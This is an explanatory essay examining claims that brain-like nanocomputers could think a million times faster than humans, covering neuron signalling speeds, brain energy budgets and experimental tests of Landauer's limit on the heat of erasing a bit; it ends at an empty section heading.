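# Nanocomputers and the physical limits of computation: could brain-like hardware run a mind at electronic speed?

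## The claim that a brain-like machine could think a million times faster

A nanocomputer is a computer whose logic elements measure a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, a scale at which individual atoms matter. K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* brought the idea to a wide public in 1986, describing what engineers could build if they could place atoms and molecules precisely. Its fifth chapter claims that a machine laid out like a human brain, but with electronic parts in place of living cells, would think roughly a million times faster than a person, limited mainly by cooling. The physics of computation, which studies how small, fast and cool a computer can be, offers ways to test that claim.

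A machine's speed-up is how many times faster than a living brain it runs the same mental process. At a speed-up of 1,000, it does 1,000 seconds of thinking in one second, and the outside world seems to slow down by the same factor. *Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik, 2011) quotes a passage in which Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine such a mind watching somebody drop a coffee mug. A mug takes a little under half a second to fall from a table one metre high. The fall would seem to last seven and a half minutes at a speed-up of 1,000, and five days at a million.

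### Neurons, switches and units of energy

The brain signals with neurons, cells that each have branching fibres for receiving signals (dendrites) and usually one long fibre for sending them (the axon). An axon meets the next cell at a synapse. Ross (2011), in *Numbers*, says a human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. The signal is a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* describes the spike moving along the axon as channels in the cell's membrane open and let charged atoms through, which changes the voltage there and makes the neighbouring channels open, like a row of dominoes. A synaptic event happens when a spike reaches a synapse and changes the receiving neuron's voltage. If enough of these events push the voltage the same way at about the same time, the receiving neuron fires its own spike.

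A computer works on bits, each either 0 or 1. It changes them with switches, which in present chips are transistors. A voltage at one terminal of a transistor turns a current between the other two on or off. A few switches wired together make a logic gate, which turns input bits into an output bit by a fixed rule (an AND gate gives 1 only when both its inputs are 1). Most processors keep their gates in step with a clock, whose rate in current machines is a few billion ticks per second. A signal must pass through a whole chain of gates between ticks, so a single transistor switches much faster than the clock ticks. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an essay from the late 1990s, Bostrom put the doubling time of processor speed at eighteen months or less. Clock rates levelled off in the following decade, and most of the growth in performance since then has come from doing more operations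 at once.

Energy is measured in joules, and lifting an apple by a metre takes about one. A watt is one joule per second, so a machine's power in watts is the energy of each operation in joules times the number of operations per second. The joule is far too large for single operations, so the natural unit is kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature. This is the typical energy of the random motion that heat gives every molecule, about 4 zeptojoules (4 × 10^-21 joules) at room temperature. A switch whose two states are separated by only about kT of energy will flip at random. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a million is six orders of magnitude. In this subject, estimates within one order of magnitude of each other count as agreeing.

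### Drexler's argument

Drexler compared the brain with electronics on switching speed and signal speed. Synapses respond in thousandths of a second, and the experimental electronic switches of his day responded about a hundred million times faster, in roughly ten trillionths of a second. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. He took the smaller ratio, a million, as the speed-up, because a machine can run no faster than its slowest stage allows.

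Suppose a spike crosses 10 centimetres of brain at 100 metres per second and then acts on a synapse. The trip takes a thousandth of a second and the synapse takes another thousandth. In the machine, a signal at 100 million metres per second covers the same distance in a billionth of a second, and the switch adds a hundredth of that. The machine is about two million times faster. The signal's trip along the wire takes nearly all of the machine's time, so a switch a thousand times faster would shorten the total by only about 1%.

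The fastest nerve fibres in the body exceed 100 metres per second. Ross gives their speed as 268 miles per hour, or about 120 metres per second, but these are the axons of motor neurons in the spinal cord. The slowest fibres, from receptors in the skin, conduct at one mile per hour. Using 120 instead of 100 lowers the speed-up from a million to about 830,000, which hardly matters for an estimate this rough.

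Drexler refined the estimate to account for how a brain learns. Synapses change their response to signals as signals pass through them, and they form and vanish over time. His design therefore put a mechanical nanocomputer beside every artificial synapse, along with molecular machinery that could rebuild the synapse's switch when the nanocomputer directed it to. He expected the device to behave almost exactly like a brain, given the right programs and messages between the nanocomputers to stand in for the brain's chemical signals. The design needs at least 100 trillion computers, one for each synapse in Ross's count. Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who wrote the book's foreword, speculated similarly about intelligent machines made from trillions of tiny processors working in parallel.

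Suppose each nanocomputer in Drexler's scheme does a billion steps per second. At a speed-up of a million, a lasting change in a synapse that takes a second in the brain must take a microsecond in the machine. That leaves time for a thousand steps, probably enough for a simple rule. But synapses also strengthen and weaken from one spike to the next, over perhaps 10 milliseconds, which leaves time for only ten steps. The scheme therefore allows enough time for slow learning but very little for the fast adjustments, which the electronic circuit would probably have to handle by itself.

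His other refinement concerns size. Nanocomputers would be smaller than synapses, and wires could be thinner than axons. Living axons are already almost as thin as they can be, according to Scientific American, because random channel openings would set off false spikes in a thinner one. He concluded that a brain-like structure would fit into less than a cubic centimetre, and that the shorter paths would raise the speed-up above ten million.

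The arithmetic is correct. A human brain fills roughly 1,300 cubic centimetres. Shrinking it to one cubic centimetre would shorten every signal path by the cube root of 1,300, or about 11 times, and raise the speed-up from one million to 11 million. That is still below the ratio of a hundred million for the switches, so the wires would remain the slow stage until every length had shrunk by a factor of 100, which would leave a brain of about one cubic millimetre.

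It is harder to tell whether the parts would fit. If 100 trillion synapses were spread evenly through one cubic centimetre, each would have a cube about 215 nanometres on a side, which would contain roughly half a billion atoms if it were solid silicon. That space must hold the switch, its nanocomputer, the rebuilding machinery and a share of the wiring and cooling. Drexler estimated that a single transistor in 1986 contained trillions of atoms, thousands of times more than the cube could hold. So the figure of ten million depends on molecular manufacturing in a way that the figure of one million does not.

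He thought only cooling might force such machines to run slower on average, and he illustrated this with a deliberately cautious design, a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels with circuits along their walls. Cables bring in 15 megawatts of electricity, and a pipe as wide as the mug drives three tons of water a minute through the channels to carry the heat away. The machine runs a million times faster than a brain and gives off a million times more heat, which implies a brain that runs on 15 watts. By his reckoning, it would do as much design work every ten seconds as an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days, since a million-fold speed-up turns ten seconds into nearly 2,800 hours. A mug holds far more than a cubic centimetre, so this design gives up most of the gain from shrinkage to make room for cooling.

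### Later versions of the claim

The million came back in 2008 with a new argument behind it. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter on AI for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, compared speeds much as Drexler had, and then brought in heat. By his figures a synaptic event releases more than a million times the least energy that physics requires for an ordinary one-bit operation, so it should be possible to run a brain a million times faster without shrinking it, cooling it or using any exotic form of computing. He made the same case that year in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which later became a book by Hanson and Yudkowsky. In a draft of the chapter Yudkowsky (2006) had already imagined how such a mind might use its time, with one week on the calendar giving it 19,500 years to think. (The exact figure is nearer 19,200.)

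Drexler and Yudkowsky both arrive at a millionfold speedup, but they describe very different machines. Drexler's sapphire mug uses as much energy per event as a brain does, so running a million times faster takes a million times the power. Yudkowsky's accelerated brain uses a millionth as much energy per event, so at that speed it could in principle run on the same few watts as a biological brain. That conclusion depends on the strong assumption that a synaptic event takes no more than about one bit operation.

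Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) called this idea "speed superintelligence", meaning a system that can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Sped up a million times, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) based an economic forecast on emulations, which are machine copies of particular brains, detailed enough to behave like the originals. He thought emulations might run anywhere from a billion times slower than a person to a million times faster, but he put the typical worker at only about a thousand times faster because running costs rise with speed.

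The most recent version of the claim is more modest about existing hardware. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for a speed-up of 10,000 on present transistors, allowing a thousand sequential transistor operations to do the work of each spike. It also holds that physics permits minds millions or even billions of times faster than ours.

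The forum post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* also allows about a thousand steps, which it counts as clock cycles, but gets a speed-up of a million, so that a subjective year passes every thirty seconds. The two estimates differ in what the thousand steps are supposed to accomplish. A machine that runs a billion steps a second, and needs a thousand for each unit of work, completes a million units a second. The speed-up is 10,000 if the unit is one spike, since a fast neuron fires a hundred times a second, and a million if the unit is a whole thought of the kind that takes a person about a second. The answer therefore depends on how many steps in a row a thought needs, which neither source measures.

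### Three separate questions

Drexler's two ratios address how fast the parts can switch and signal, the question on which his numbers have held up best. But a computer runs more slowly than its individual switches. A single switch is a hundred million times faster than a synapse, while a present processor, running at billions of ticks per second, is only a few million times faster, and time spent fetching data from memory can reduce that advantage further.

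Transistors that switch a billion times a second may still be useless for a fast brain-like machine if a hundred trillion of them, packed closely together, would melt from their own heat. Scientific American's *How Nerve Cells Communicate* says the brain uses a millionth of the energy that a digital computer needs for the equivalent operation, whereas Yudkowsky says it uses a million times the physical minimum, or half a million times in a later passage that *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes and disputes. These claims are compatible because the first compares the brain with computers that had been built and the second compares it with the physical limit. But a reader who sees only one of them will misjudge how near a fast brain-like machine is.

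The third question is whether the whole machine would still be a mind. Ratios between parts cannot settle this, because they assume that one artificial part does the job of one living part. The If Anyone Builds It supplement describes a simple machine in which every neuron is either firing or not and fixed circuitry determines which ones fire next. According to the supplement, such a machine would run at transistor speed, but it probably would not do what a brain does, since real spikes rise and fall at different rates. It also could never learn, because its rules are part of the wiring. Drexler's nanocomputers were meant to provide the ability to learn. Each addition that makes the copy more faithful takes more steps and more energy, so the answer to this question changes the answers to the other two.

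Running a perfect copy of a brain faster would also not change what kind of mind it was. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay that did much to popularise the idea of machines surpassing people, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Drexler himself distinguished faster hardware from machine intelligence. Twenty years after the first edition of his book, he reported in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006) that computer power had grown 10,000-fold, but that revolutionary advances in machine intelligence "continued to await new ideas".

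## What limits the speed of living neurons

Drexler assumed that a synapse takes one millisecond and that signals travel along an axon at 100 metres per second. Both figures are close to the fastest that neurons achieve. Most connections in the brain are slower, and the delay at each step has a different physical cause.

### One signal, step by step

When a spike reaches the end of an axon, its voltage opens calcium channels there. The calcium makes small packets of a chemical, the neurotransmitter, merge with the cell's membrane and release their contents. Release takes a few tenths of a millisecond at body temperature. The transmitter then diffuses across a gap about 20 nanometres wide. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so crossing this short gap takes only about a microsecond. The transmitter then binds to receptors, channels that open within another few tenths of a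 millisecond and let sodium ions into the receiving cell.

The longest delay usually comes next, while the incoming ions charge the membrane. The membrane is an insulating film between two salty fluids, so it stores charge as a capacitor does, and its voltage changes only as that charge builds up. Channels that are already open let some of the charge leak away, so the membrane also has a resistance. Multiplying the resistance by the capacitance gives the time constant, which is the time the voltage takes to get about 63% of the way to its final value. A square centimetre of membrane has a capacitance of about one microfarad. In an ordinary neuron of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, the same area has a resistance of some 10,000 to 20,000 ohms, which gives a time constant of 10 to 20 milliseconds. The time constant doesn't depend on the cell's size, because a larger membrane stores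 more charge but also leaks more. A strong burst of inputs can push the cell to its firing threshold sooner than this.

Once a neuron's voltage passes the threshold, its sodium channels open in a fraction of a millisecond, and the spike lasts about one millisecond. The channels then shut and need roughly another millisecond to reset, and during this refractory period the cell cannot fire again. Together, the spike and the reset limit the cell to somewhere under 1,000 spikes per second, close to the upper rate of 1,000 given in *Brain Efficiency*, a forum post on the physical limits of brains and computers. Cortical neurons rarely approach this rate. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, cites recordings from monkeys in which neurons engaged in a task fired up to 100 times a second, at least for short periods.

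### Why thicker axons are faster

The spike still has to travel to the next cell, and its speed depends on how far current spreads along the inside of the axon to open the channels ahead. Doubling the diameter of a bare axon makes the core four times better at carrying current, but also doubles the membrane area through which current escapes. The ratio between the two therefore doubles, and the current reaches about 1.4 times as far, because distance grows with the square root of that ratio. The membrane takes as long to charge as before, so the spike moves about 1.4 times faster. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* also gives a gain of about 40%.

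Bare axons in the human cortex average 0.3 micrometres across, according to Lennie, and conduct at about half a metre per second or less. The squid's giant axon, also bare, is about half a millimetre thick and conducts at 20 to 25 metres per second. This roughly fits the rule that speed rises with the square root of thickness, by which an axon 1,700 times thicker should be about 41 times faster.

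Many long axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulator with small gaps at regular intervals. Myelin reduces both the leak and the capacitance, so the spike has to be renewed only at the gaps. In a fibre twice as thick, the myelin is also twice as thick and the gaps are twice as far apart. Each stretch between gaps still takes the same time to charge, because the lower resistance of the core offsets the greater length. The spike travels twice as far in that time, so its speed is proportional to the fibre's diameter, at about 6 metres per second per micrometre. A fibre 20 micrometres thick reaches 120 metres per second, the speed Ross gives for motor neurons. Most long fibres inside the brain are only about one micrometre thick and conduct at 5 to 10 metres per second.

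At 10 metres per second, a spike takes 10 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain. The synapse and membrane add another 10, for a total of 20 milliseconds, ten times longer than Drexler's figures imply for the same path. An electronic signal takes about a billionth of a second, so the ratio for an ordinary long connection is about 20 million rather than two million. His estimate was therefore cautious on this point, provided a single switch can do everything the synapse and membrane do.

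### The energy budget

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Lennie cites a median consumption of 77 milligrams of glucose a minute in young adults. Glucose releases about 15.6 kilojoules per gram, so this comes to 20 watts. Cells convert roughly half of this energy into ATP, the molecule that powers most of their machinery. Most of the ATP used for signalling drives pumps that push sodium ions back out of the cell, at one ATP for every three ions. Researchers can therefore estimate the energy a spike uses by counting the sodium ions it lets in.

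*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) attributes 47% of the signaling energy in rodent grey matter to spikes, 34% to the effects of the transmitter glutamate on receiving cells, and 13% to the resting potential, the steady voltage that a neuron maintains between spikes. Lennie scaled their method to the human cortex, where an average neuron has 17,500 synapses and ten centimetres of local axon. Assuming that half of the synapses fail to respond to any given spike, he estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, or about 0.2 billionths of a joule. Currents in the receiving cells account for 52% of this and conduction along the axon for 33%.

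He then calculated the firing rate from the energy supply. The cortex uses 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute. Blocking the sodium pump with a drug halves the energy use of brain tissue, so the pump uses about half of the supply. Three quarters of that half maintains the resting potentials of neurons and their supporting cells. The rest is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per second in each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons, or one every six seconds.

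This number is surprisingly low, and one input to it has since changed. Attwell and Laughlin had multiplied the minimum sodium entry of a spike by four, a factor measured in the squid's giant axon. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) replaced this factor with 1.24, which other researchers had measured in the cortical neurons of mammals. The change lowered spikes' estimated share of signalling energy in the rat's cortex to 21% and raised the share of receptor currents to 50%. Putting the new factor into Lennie's calculation lowers the energy per spike by about a quarter, but raises the average rate only to 0.22 per second. Other errors may have the opposite effect. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review, suggests that the budgets underestimate the energy used to recycle the transmitter packets.

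Electrode recordings usually give higher firing rates than Lennie's energy-based estimate. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites averages of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second in rodents. But electrodes find active cells more easily than silent ones, as Lennie points out, and human cortex uses glucose at a third of the rate of rat cortex. Even when he chose every uncertain value to minimize the energy needed per spike, the calculated rate was only 0.94 spikes per second. By his best estimate, at 1.8 spikes per second the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. An average between 0.1 and 1 spike per second therefore seems right for people.

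Researchers disagree more about how much of the energy goes into computation. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, count as computation the work of combining inputs until a cell fires. They estimate that this takes only 0.1 watts of ATP, while communication takes 3.5 watts. The larger share found for receptor currents, half of signalling energy, assumes a rat whose neurons fire four times a second. At 0.16 spikes per second, Lennie's figure for receptor currents is about 0.3 watts across the human cortex, three times Levy and Calvert's figure for computation, which is a modest difference for this subject.

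### Synaptic events per second

Lennie's figures for synapse density and cortical volume give 3.3 × 10^14 synapses in the cortex. Dividing his energy total by that number gives about 170,000 ATP molecules per synapse per second, which is within the range of 160,000 to 280,000 that *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) gives for primates. The cortex has only 19 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons but most of its synapses.

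If cortical neurons fire 0.16 to 0.94 spikes per second, 0.5 to 3.1 × 10^14 spikes reach cortical synapses every second. Lennie assumes that half of these arrivals fail, which leaves 0.3 to 1.6 × 10^14 synaptic events. *Brain performance in TEPS*, an AI Impacts comparison of how fast the brain and supercomputers pass messages, uses 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. It counts every arrival and gets 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 per second, but the top of that range needs a firing rate that Lennie's energy budget rules out. About 10^14 events per second is a fair central estimate, uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction.

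### Could living tissue run faster?

The simplest way to speed up a neuron would be to put more open channels in its membrane. Ten times as many would cut the membrane's resistance, and therefore its time constant, by a factor of ten. They would also let in ten times as much sodium at rest, which the pumps would have to remove. By Lennie's breakdown of the cortex's energy budget, if every cortical neuron were built this way and also fired ten times as often, the cortex would use about five times its present energy. If the rest of the brain's energy use rose by the same factor, the brain would need as much as the whole body uses now, and the person would have to eat nearly twice as much.

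Some neurons do work this way. Cells in the medial superior olive, a part of the brainstem that helps to locate sounds, have a time constant under one millisecond and respond to differences of tens of microseconds between a sound's arrival at each ear. Remme, Rinzel and Schreiber (2018), in *Function and energy consumption constrain neuronal biophysics in a canonical computation*, modelled one of these cells and found that it uses 6.2 billion ATP molecules a second while processing a steady tone. That is about five times what Lennie's numbers give for an average cortical neuron, even though the cortical neuron has over 30 times as much membrane. Heavy input, at hundreds of spikes per second, accounts for part of the difference. The benefit of speed evidently justifies this energy use in a small nucleus, but there is little sign that whole brains use energy at such a rate. Herculano-Houzel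 (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, estimated that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans.

The main drawback of faster axons is the space they take up. To conduct ten times faster, an insulated axon must be ten times thicker, which gives it a hundred times the volume for the same length. White matter, the tissue made of long insulated axons, takes up a little under half of the brain. Thickening all of its axons tenfold would enlarge the brain, which would lengthen the axons and enlarge the brain further. If path lengths grow in proportion to the brain's width, the brain would end up with about 290 times its current volume and 6.6 times its width. Spikes would still take about two-thirds as long to cross it as they do now.

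Synapses leave little room to insulate the bare axons of the cortex. An average neuron makes 17,500 contacts along 100 millimetres of local axon, or one every 6 micrometres, and each contact needs exposed membrane. Better insulation on the long fibres could help somewhat. Some prawns have insulated giant axons that conduct at about 200 metres per second, nearly twice the human maximum.

Warmth speeds up nearly every process in a neuron. Channel proteins change shape about three times faster for each rise of 10 °C, though conduction speeds up by less than a factor of two. Human nerve cells begin to suffer damage at around 42 °C, about five degrees above normal body temperature, so warming could speed up their channels by a factor of only 1.7. Birds have body temperatures of about 41 °C, and swordfish warm their eyes and brain above the temperature of the sea, which lets them follow faster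 movement. Heat can also stop signalling. In the squid's giant axon, spikes shrink as the temperature rises and fail somewhere between 35 and 40 °C, because the channels that end the spike open too soon.

Signals have less distance to travel in a smaller brain. They take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's, according to Scientific American, but a bee has far fewer neurons. Shrinking a person's neurons while keeping all of them would help only a little, because axons that are too thin fire too many false spikes. Simon Laughlin, the Cambridge neuroscientist who worked on the 2001 energy budget, and his colleagues put the minimum thickness at 150 to 200 nanometres, and the average cortical axon is less than twice that thick. Thinner axons also carry signals more slowly, so halving every dimension would shorten travel times by only about 30%. Laughlin thinks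 the thinnest axons may already fire about six false spikes a second. This can be true of only a small minority of axons, since that rate would use many times the average neuron's whole energy budget.

Combining these changes gives a rough upper estimate of the speed-up. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to cross an ordinary connection, half of it in the axon and half in the synapse and membrane. More channels and five degrees of warming could cut the synapse and membrane time to under a millisecond, if transmitter release sped up as well. Warming could also cut the axon time to about 7.5 milliseconds. The total would then be about 8 milliseconds, a speed-up of two to three times. Single neurons with short connections could speed up by a factor of ten or more.

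*Brain Efficiency* explains the brain's slowness as a way of saving energy, on the disputed premise that the brain already works near the least energy that physics allows. It estimates that electronic switches running at the brain's tiny voltages could still operate in the megahertz range, about a thousand times faster than neurons. Fast brainstem cells partly support the energy explanation, since they show that neurons can run faster when they use more energy. But even with more energy, sodium channels would need most of a millisecond to reset, and current would have to flow through salt water, which resists it about 60 million times more than copper does. A million-fold speed-up therefore requires switches that do not depend on proteins changing shape and wires that conduct far better than the inside of a cell.

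## The least heat needed to erase a bit

Faster switches and better wires would remove most of the delays of living tissue, but each switching operation would still give off some heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must give off a minimum amount of heat. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, trace the subject back to John von Neumann, who asked in lectures in 1948 whether a computer has to give off heat at all.

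### Why erasing releases heat

A box in surroundings at temperature T can store a bit if it has a partition down the middle and a single gas molecule inside. The bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right. Erasing the bit means moving the molecule to the left half, whichever half it started in. The procedure has to be the same in both cases, because a machine that first checked the molecule's position would hold a record of it and would then have to erase that record.

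One way to erase the bit is to pull out the partition, letting the molecule wander through the whole box, and then slowly push a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. The partition then goes back in and the piston comes out. Only the piston's inward stroke takes work. A single molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, and adding up pressure times change in volume, from the full box to half of it, gives kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT. The molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, which hasn't changed, so all of this work leaves the box as heat.

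A better piston could not lower the figure. The entropy of a system is k times the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely states it can be in. Erasure reduces two states to one, so the bit's entropy falls by k ln 2. *Bennett clocking of quantum dot cellular automata* applies the same count to electronic bits. Total entropy cannot fall, by the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2, which is called the Landauer limit.

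At body temperature, 310 kelvin, kT is 4.28 zeptojoules and the limit is 2.97 zeptojoules per bit. One watt therefore allows at most 3.4 × 10^20 erasures per second. The limit applies to any step that loses information, including most ordinary logic. An AND gate with random inputs takes in two bits, but its output carries only 0.81 bits of information because it is 0 three times out of four. If the machine then discards the inputs, it loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.5 zeptojoules of heat. Gates that keep enough information to recover their inputs are not subject to this minimum.

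Physicists trust the limit partly because erasure that took no work would break the second law of thermodynamics. Suppose a machine detects which half of the box the molecule is in and slides a piston into the empty half, which takes no work. The molecule then pushes the piston back and delivers kT ln 2 of work, drawing heat from the surroundings. A machine that could repeat this forever would turn heat into work with no other effect, which the second law forbids. But the machine has to record which half the molecule was in, and clearing that record takes at least as much work as the machine gained. Chattopadhyay and colleagues credit Charles Bennett with showing, in 1982, that gathering and storing the information can in principle take no work, so erasing it must require the work.

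Refrigerating a computer in a room at 300 kelvin does not reduce the minimum total heat released by erasing a bit, even though the limit is proportional to temperature. At 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, erasing a bit can release as little as 0.04 zeptojoules. But the refrigerator must then move that heat into the room, and even an ideal refrigerator gives off 75 times as much heat at its warm end as it takes in at its cold end. The total is 2.9 zeptojoules, the same as the limit at 300 kelvin. Real refrigerators use much more energy than ideal ones. Only releasing the heat somewhere colder, such as outer space, would reduce the total.

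Landauer considered bits whose two states take up equal room, and memories whose states differ in size can seem to beat his limit. *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (Rai and Das, 2025) simulates a particle that moves between two wells of different widths. In one version, the particle spends 71% of its time in the wider well, so confining it there needs only kT ln(1/0.71), about half the Landauer limit.

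The reduction in heat disappears over a full cycle of erasing and writing. Suppose one well is four times as wide as the other, and the bit is equally likely to be in either. Erasing into the wide well can then release no heat on average, because half of the bits expand fourfold and absorb kT ln 4 each, which cancels the kT ln 2 per bit that erasure would otherwise release. Writing new data squeezes half of the bits back into the narrow well, which releases kT ln 4 each, or kT ln 2 per bit on average. Barkeshli shows more generally, in *Dissipationless Information Erasure and Landauer's Principle*, that with unequal states the heat can be released at any step of the write-erase cycle. The protocols in *Nonequilibrium information erasure below kTln2* (2018) get below the limit in a similar way, by using up energy that went into preparing the memory.

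### Testing the limit

Three zeptojoules is far too little heat for a thermometer to detect, so most experiments track a small object moving under known forces and calculate the work and heat from its path.

Antoine Bérut and colleagues first measured this heat in 2012 (Johnston 2012, *Wiping data will cost you energy*). They used a laser to hold a glass bead, about two micrometres across, in one of two wells in water. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the wells, moved the water past the bead to push it towards the chosen well, and then restored the barrier. The average heat fell as the cycles became longer, and it approached kT ln 2 when they lasted tens of seconds.

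Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer (2014) used no physical wells. A camera tracked a particle in water while a computer adjusted the voltages around it many times a second to reproduce the forces that two wells would have exerted. In the limit of slow erasure, the work was about 0.71 kT, against a prediction of 0.69 kT. They also ran a control that moved the particle in a similar way without reducing the number of states it could be in, and the work fell close to zero. The motion alone therefore probably does not explain the heat.

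*Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) extended the test to magnetic storage. A small elongated magnet is most stable when magnetised in either direction along its length, and these two directions store the bit. A magnetic field across the magnet removes the barrier between them, and a second field along its length selects the final direction. The energy lost is the area of the loop that the magnetisation traces as the fields rise and fall. In the version published in 2016, the loss agreed with the Landauer limit to within two standard deviations.

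The most precise of these tests uses a cantilever, a tiny vibrating beam. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026) describes one that vibrates in air about 1,090 times a second. Electrostatic forces create two energy wells with a barrier of 12.5 kT between them. When each erasure took roughly 0.2 seconds, about 100 times the beam's relaxation time, the work matched the limit with an uncertainty of 1%.

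These figures leave out the energy used by the equipment that supplies the forces. A trapping laser of ten milliwatts uses 0.3 joules in half a minute, 10^20 times the heat released by the bit. This doesn't weaken the tests of Landauer's argument, which concerns only the bit and its surroundings, but the equipment's energy use matters to anyone who wants to build a computer on these principles.

None of these objects resembles a memory chip, either. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, tested a silicon version of DRAM, the main memory in nearly every computer. A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, and a transistor controls whether charge can flow in or out. Their cell was small enough for a neighbouring transistor to detect single electrons entering and leaving. They ran 1,998 erasure cycles at 300 kelvin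 and gave the electrons enough time to settle, but the cell released more heat than the limit at every setting. The heat also kept rising as the error rate fell.

The result follows from how the cell's energy varies with its charge. A bead in one of two wells can rest there indefinitely, and so can a magnet pointing one way. A capacitor has only one resting level of charge at a given voltage, so a stored 0 or 1 is a charge displaced from that level, which the transistor keeps from flowing back while it is off. When the transistor turns on, the charge returns to the resting level and its extra energy becomes heat, however slowly the rest of the procedure goes.

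*Charge discreteness and the energy efficiency of information erasure* (Shimizu, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, gives a formula for this loss. In a cell that holds many electrons, the loss is ½ kT z², where z is the distance between a stored level and the dividing line between 0 and 1, measured in standard deviations of the thermal jitter. Keeping errors to one in 1,000 requires a z of 3.1, which gives a loss of 4.8 kT. At one error in 10^15, z is 7.9 and the loss is 32 kT, about 45 times the Landauer limit.

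The loss would vanish in a cell so small that only two charge states were possible. The experimental cell would reach that regime only below about 25 kelvin. At room temperature, the capacitor would have to be smaller than one attofarad, some 10,000 times smaller than those in present memory chips. Its signal would be about one electron, which is hard to read.

### The cost of speed

In most of these systems friction decides how much a faster erasure costs. Dragging a bead through water takes a force proportional to its speed, so covering a distance d in a time τ takes energy proportional to d²/τ. Halving the time doubles the loss. For the best possible procedure that lets the system settle by the end, the average work is

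W = kT (ln 2 + B/τ)

where B is a time comparable to the time the object would take to diffuse from one state to the other unaided. If half of the bits have to move and the others are already in place, B is about d²/2D, where D is the object's diffusion coefficient.

For a two-micrometre bead in water, D is about 0.24 square micrometres per second. With wells 1.45 micrometres apart, as in Bérut's experiment, B is about four seconds. An erasure lasting four seconds therefore releases at least 1.7 kT of heat, and getting within 10% of the Landauer limit takes about a minute.

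Smaller and more mobile objects lose far less heat to friction at a given erasure speed. An electron in silicon has a D of roughly 36 square centimetres per second, which gives a B of about 0.014 trillionths of a second over 10 nanometres. At a billion erasures per second, friction on the electron itself would add only about a hundred-thousandth of kT. Diffusion is a crude description of an electron over so short a distance, and the wires that control it also have resistance, but the estimate suggests that the slow bead experiments are a poor guide to the speed of nanoscale electronics.

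Very fast erasures can also save energy by stopping early. The bead only has to cross the midpoint, which halves the distance, and friction losses grow with the square of distance, so the loss falls to a quarter. Barros and colleagues cite this fourfold saving for erasures shorter than B. In *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control* (2026), Cai, Jiang and colleagues calculated the minimum energy needed when an experimenter can only tilt the wells and change the barrier. In the limit of very fast erasure, this minimum still grows as 1/τ and otherwise depends only on the spread of starting positions and the required success rate. As that rate approaches 100%, the minimum in this limit approaches a ceiling, so near-perfect reliability takes only a little more energy than good reliability. The ceiling is twice the energy the same erasure would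 take if the experimenter could shape the forces freely, because tilting the wells moves all of the starting positions, not only the half that need to move.

Systems with little friction behave differently because they can carry energy through the operation without immediately losing it. The cantilever is one such system. Barros and colleagues used machine learning on a simulation of it to find efficient schedules for the forces applied to it. For erasures much longer than the relaxation time of about two milliseconds, the learned schedules took about as much work as a simple one, and both followed the 1/τ rule. At about one millisecond per erasure, the learned schedule needed a quarter of the work. At speeds where the simple schedule failed completely, the learned one failed between once in 100 and once in 1,000 attempts.

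As the erasures became faster, the work grew more slowly than the trend for slow erasures, because the beam had no time to exchange heat with the air. A fast erasure squeezes the beam into half the space with its heat trapped inside, which doubles its temperature and takes kT of work instead of 0.69 kT. Friction adds to the work, but it adds less for a beam that vibrates longer before dying down. Speed alone therefore need not multiply the work, though a failure rate of one in 1,000 is far too high for a computer.

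### Must the energy of the barrier be lost?

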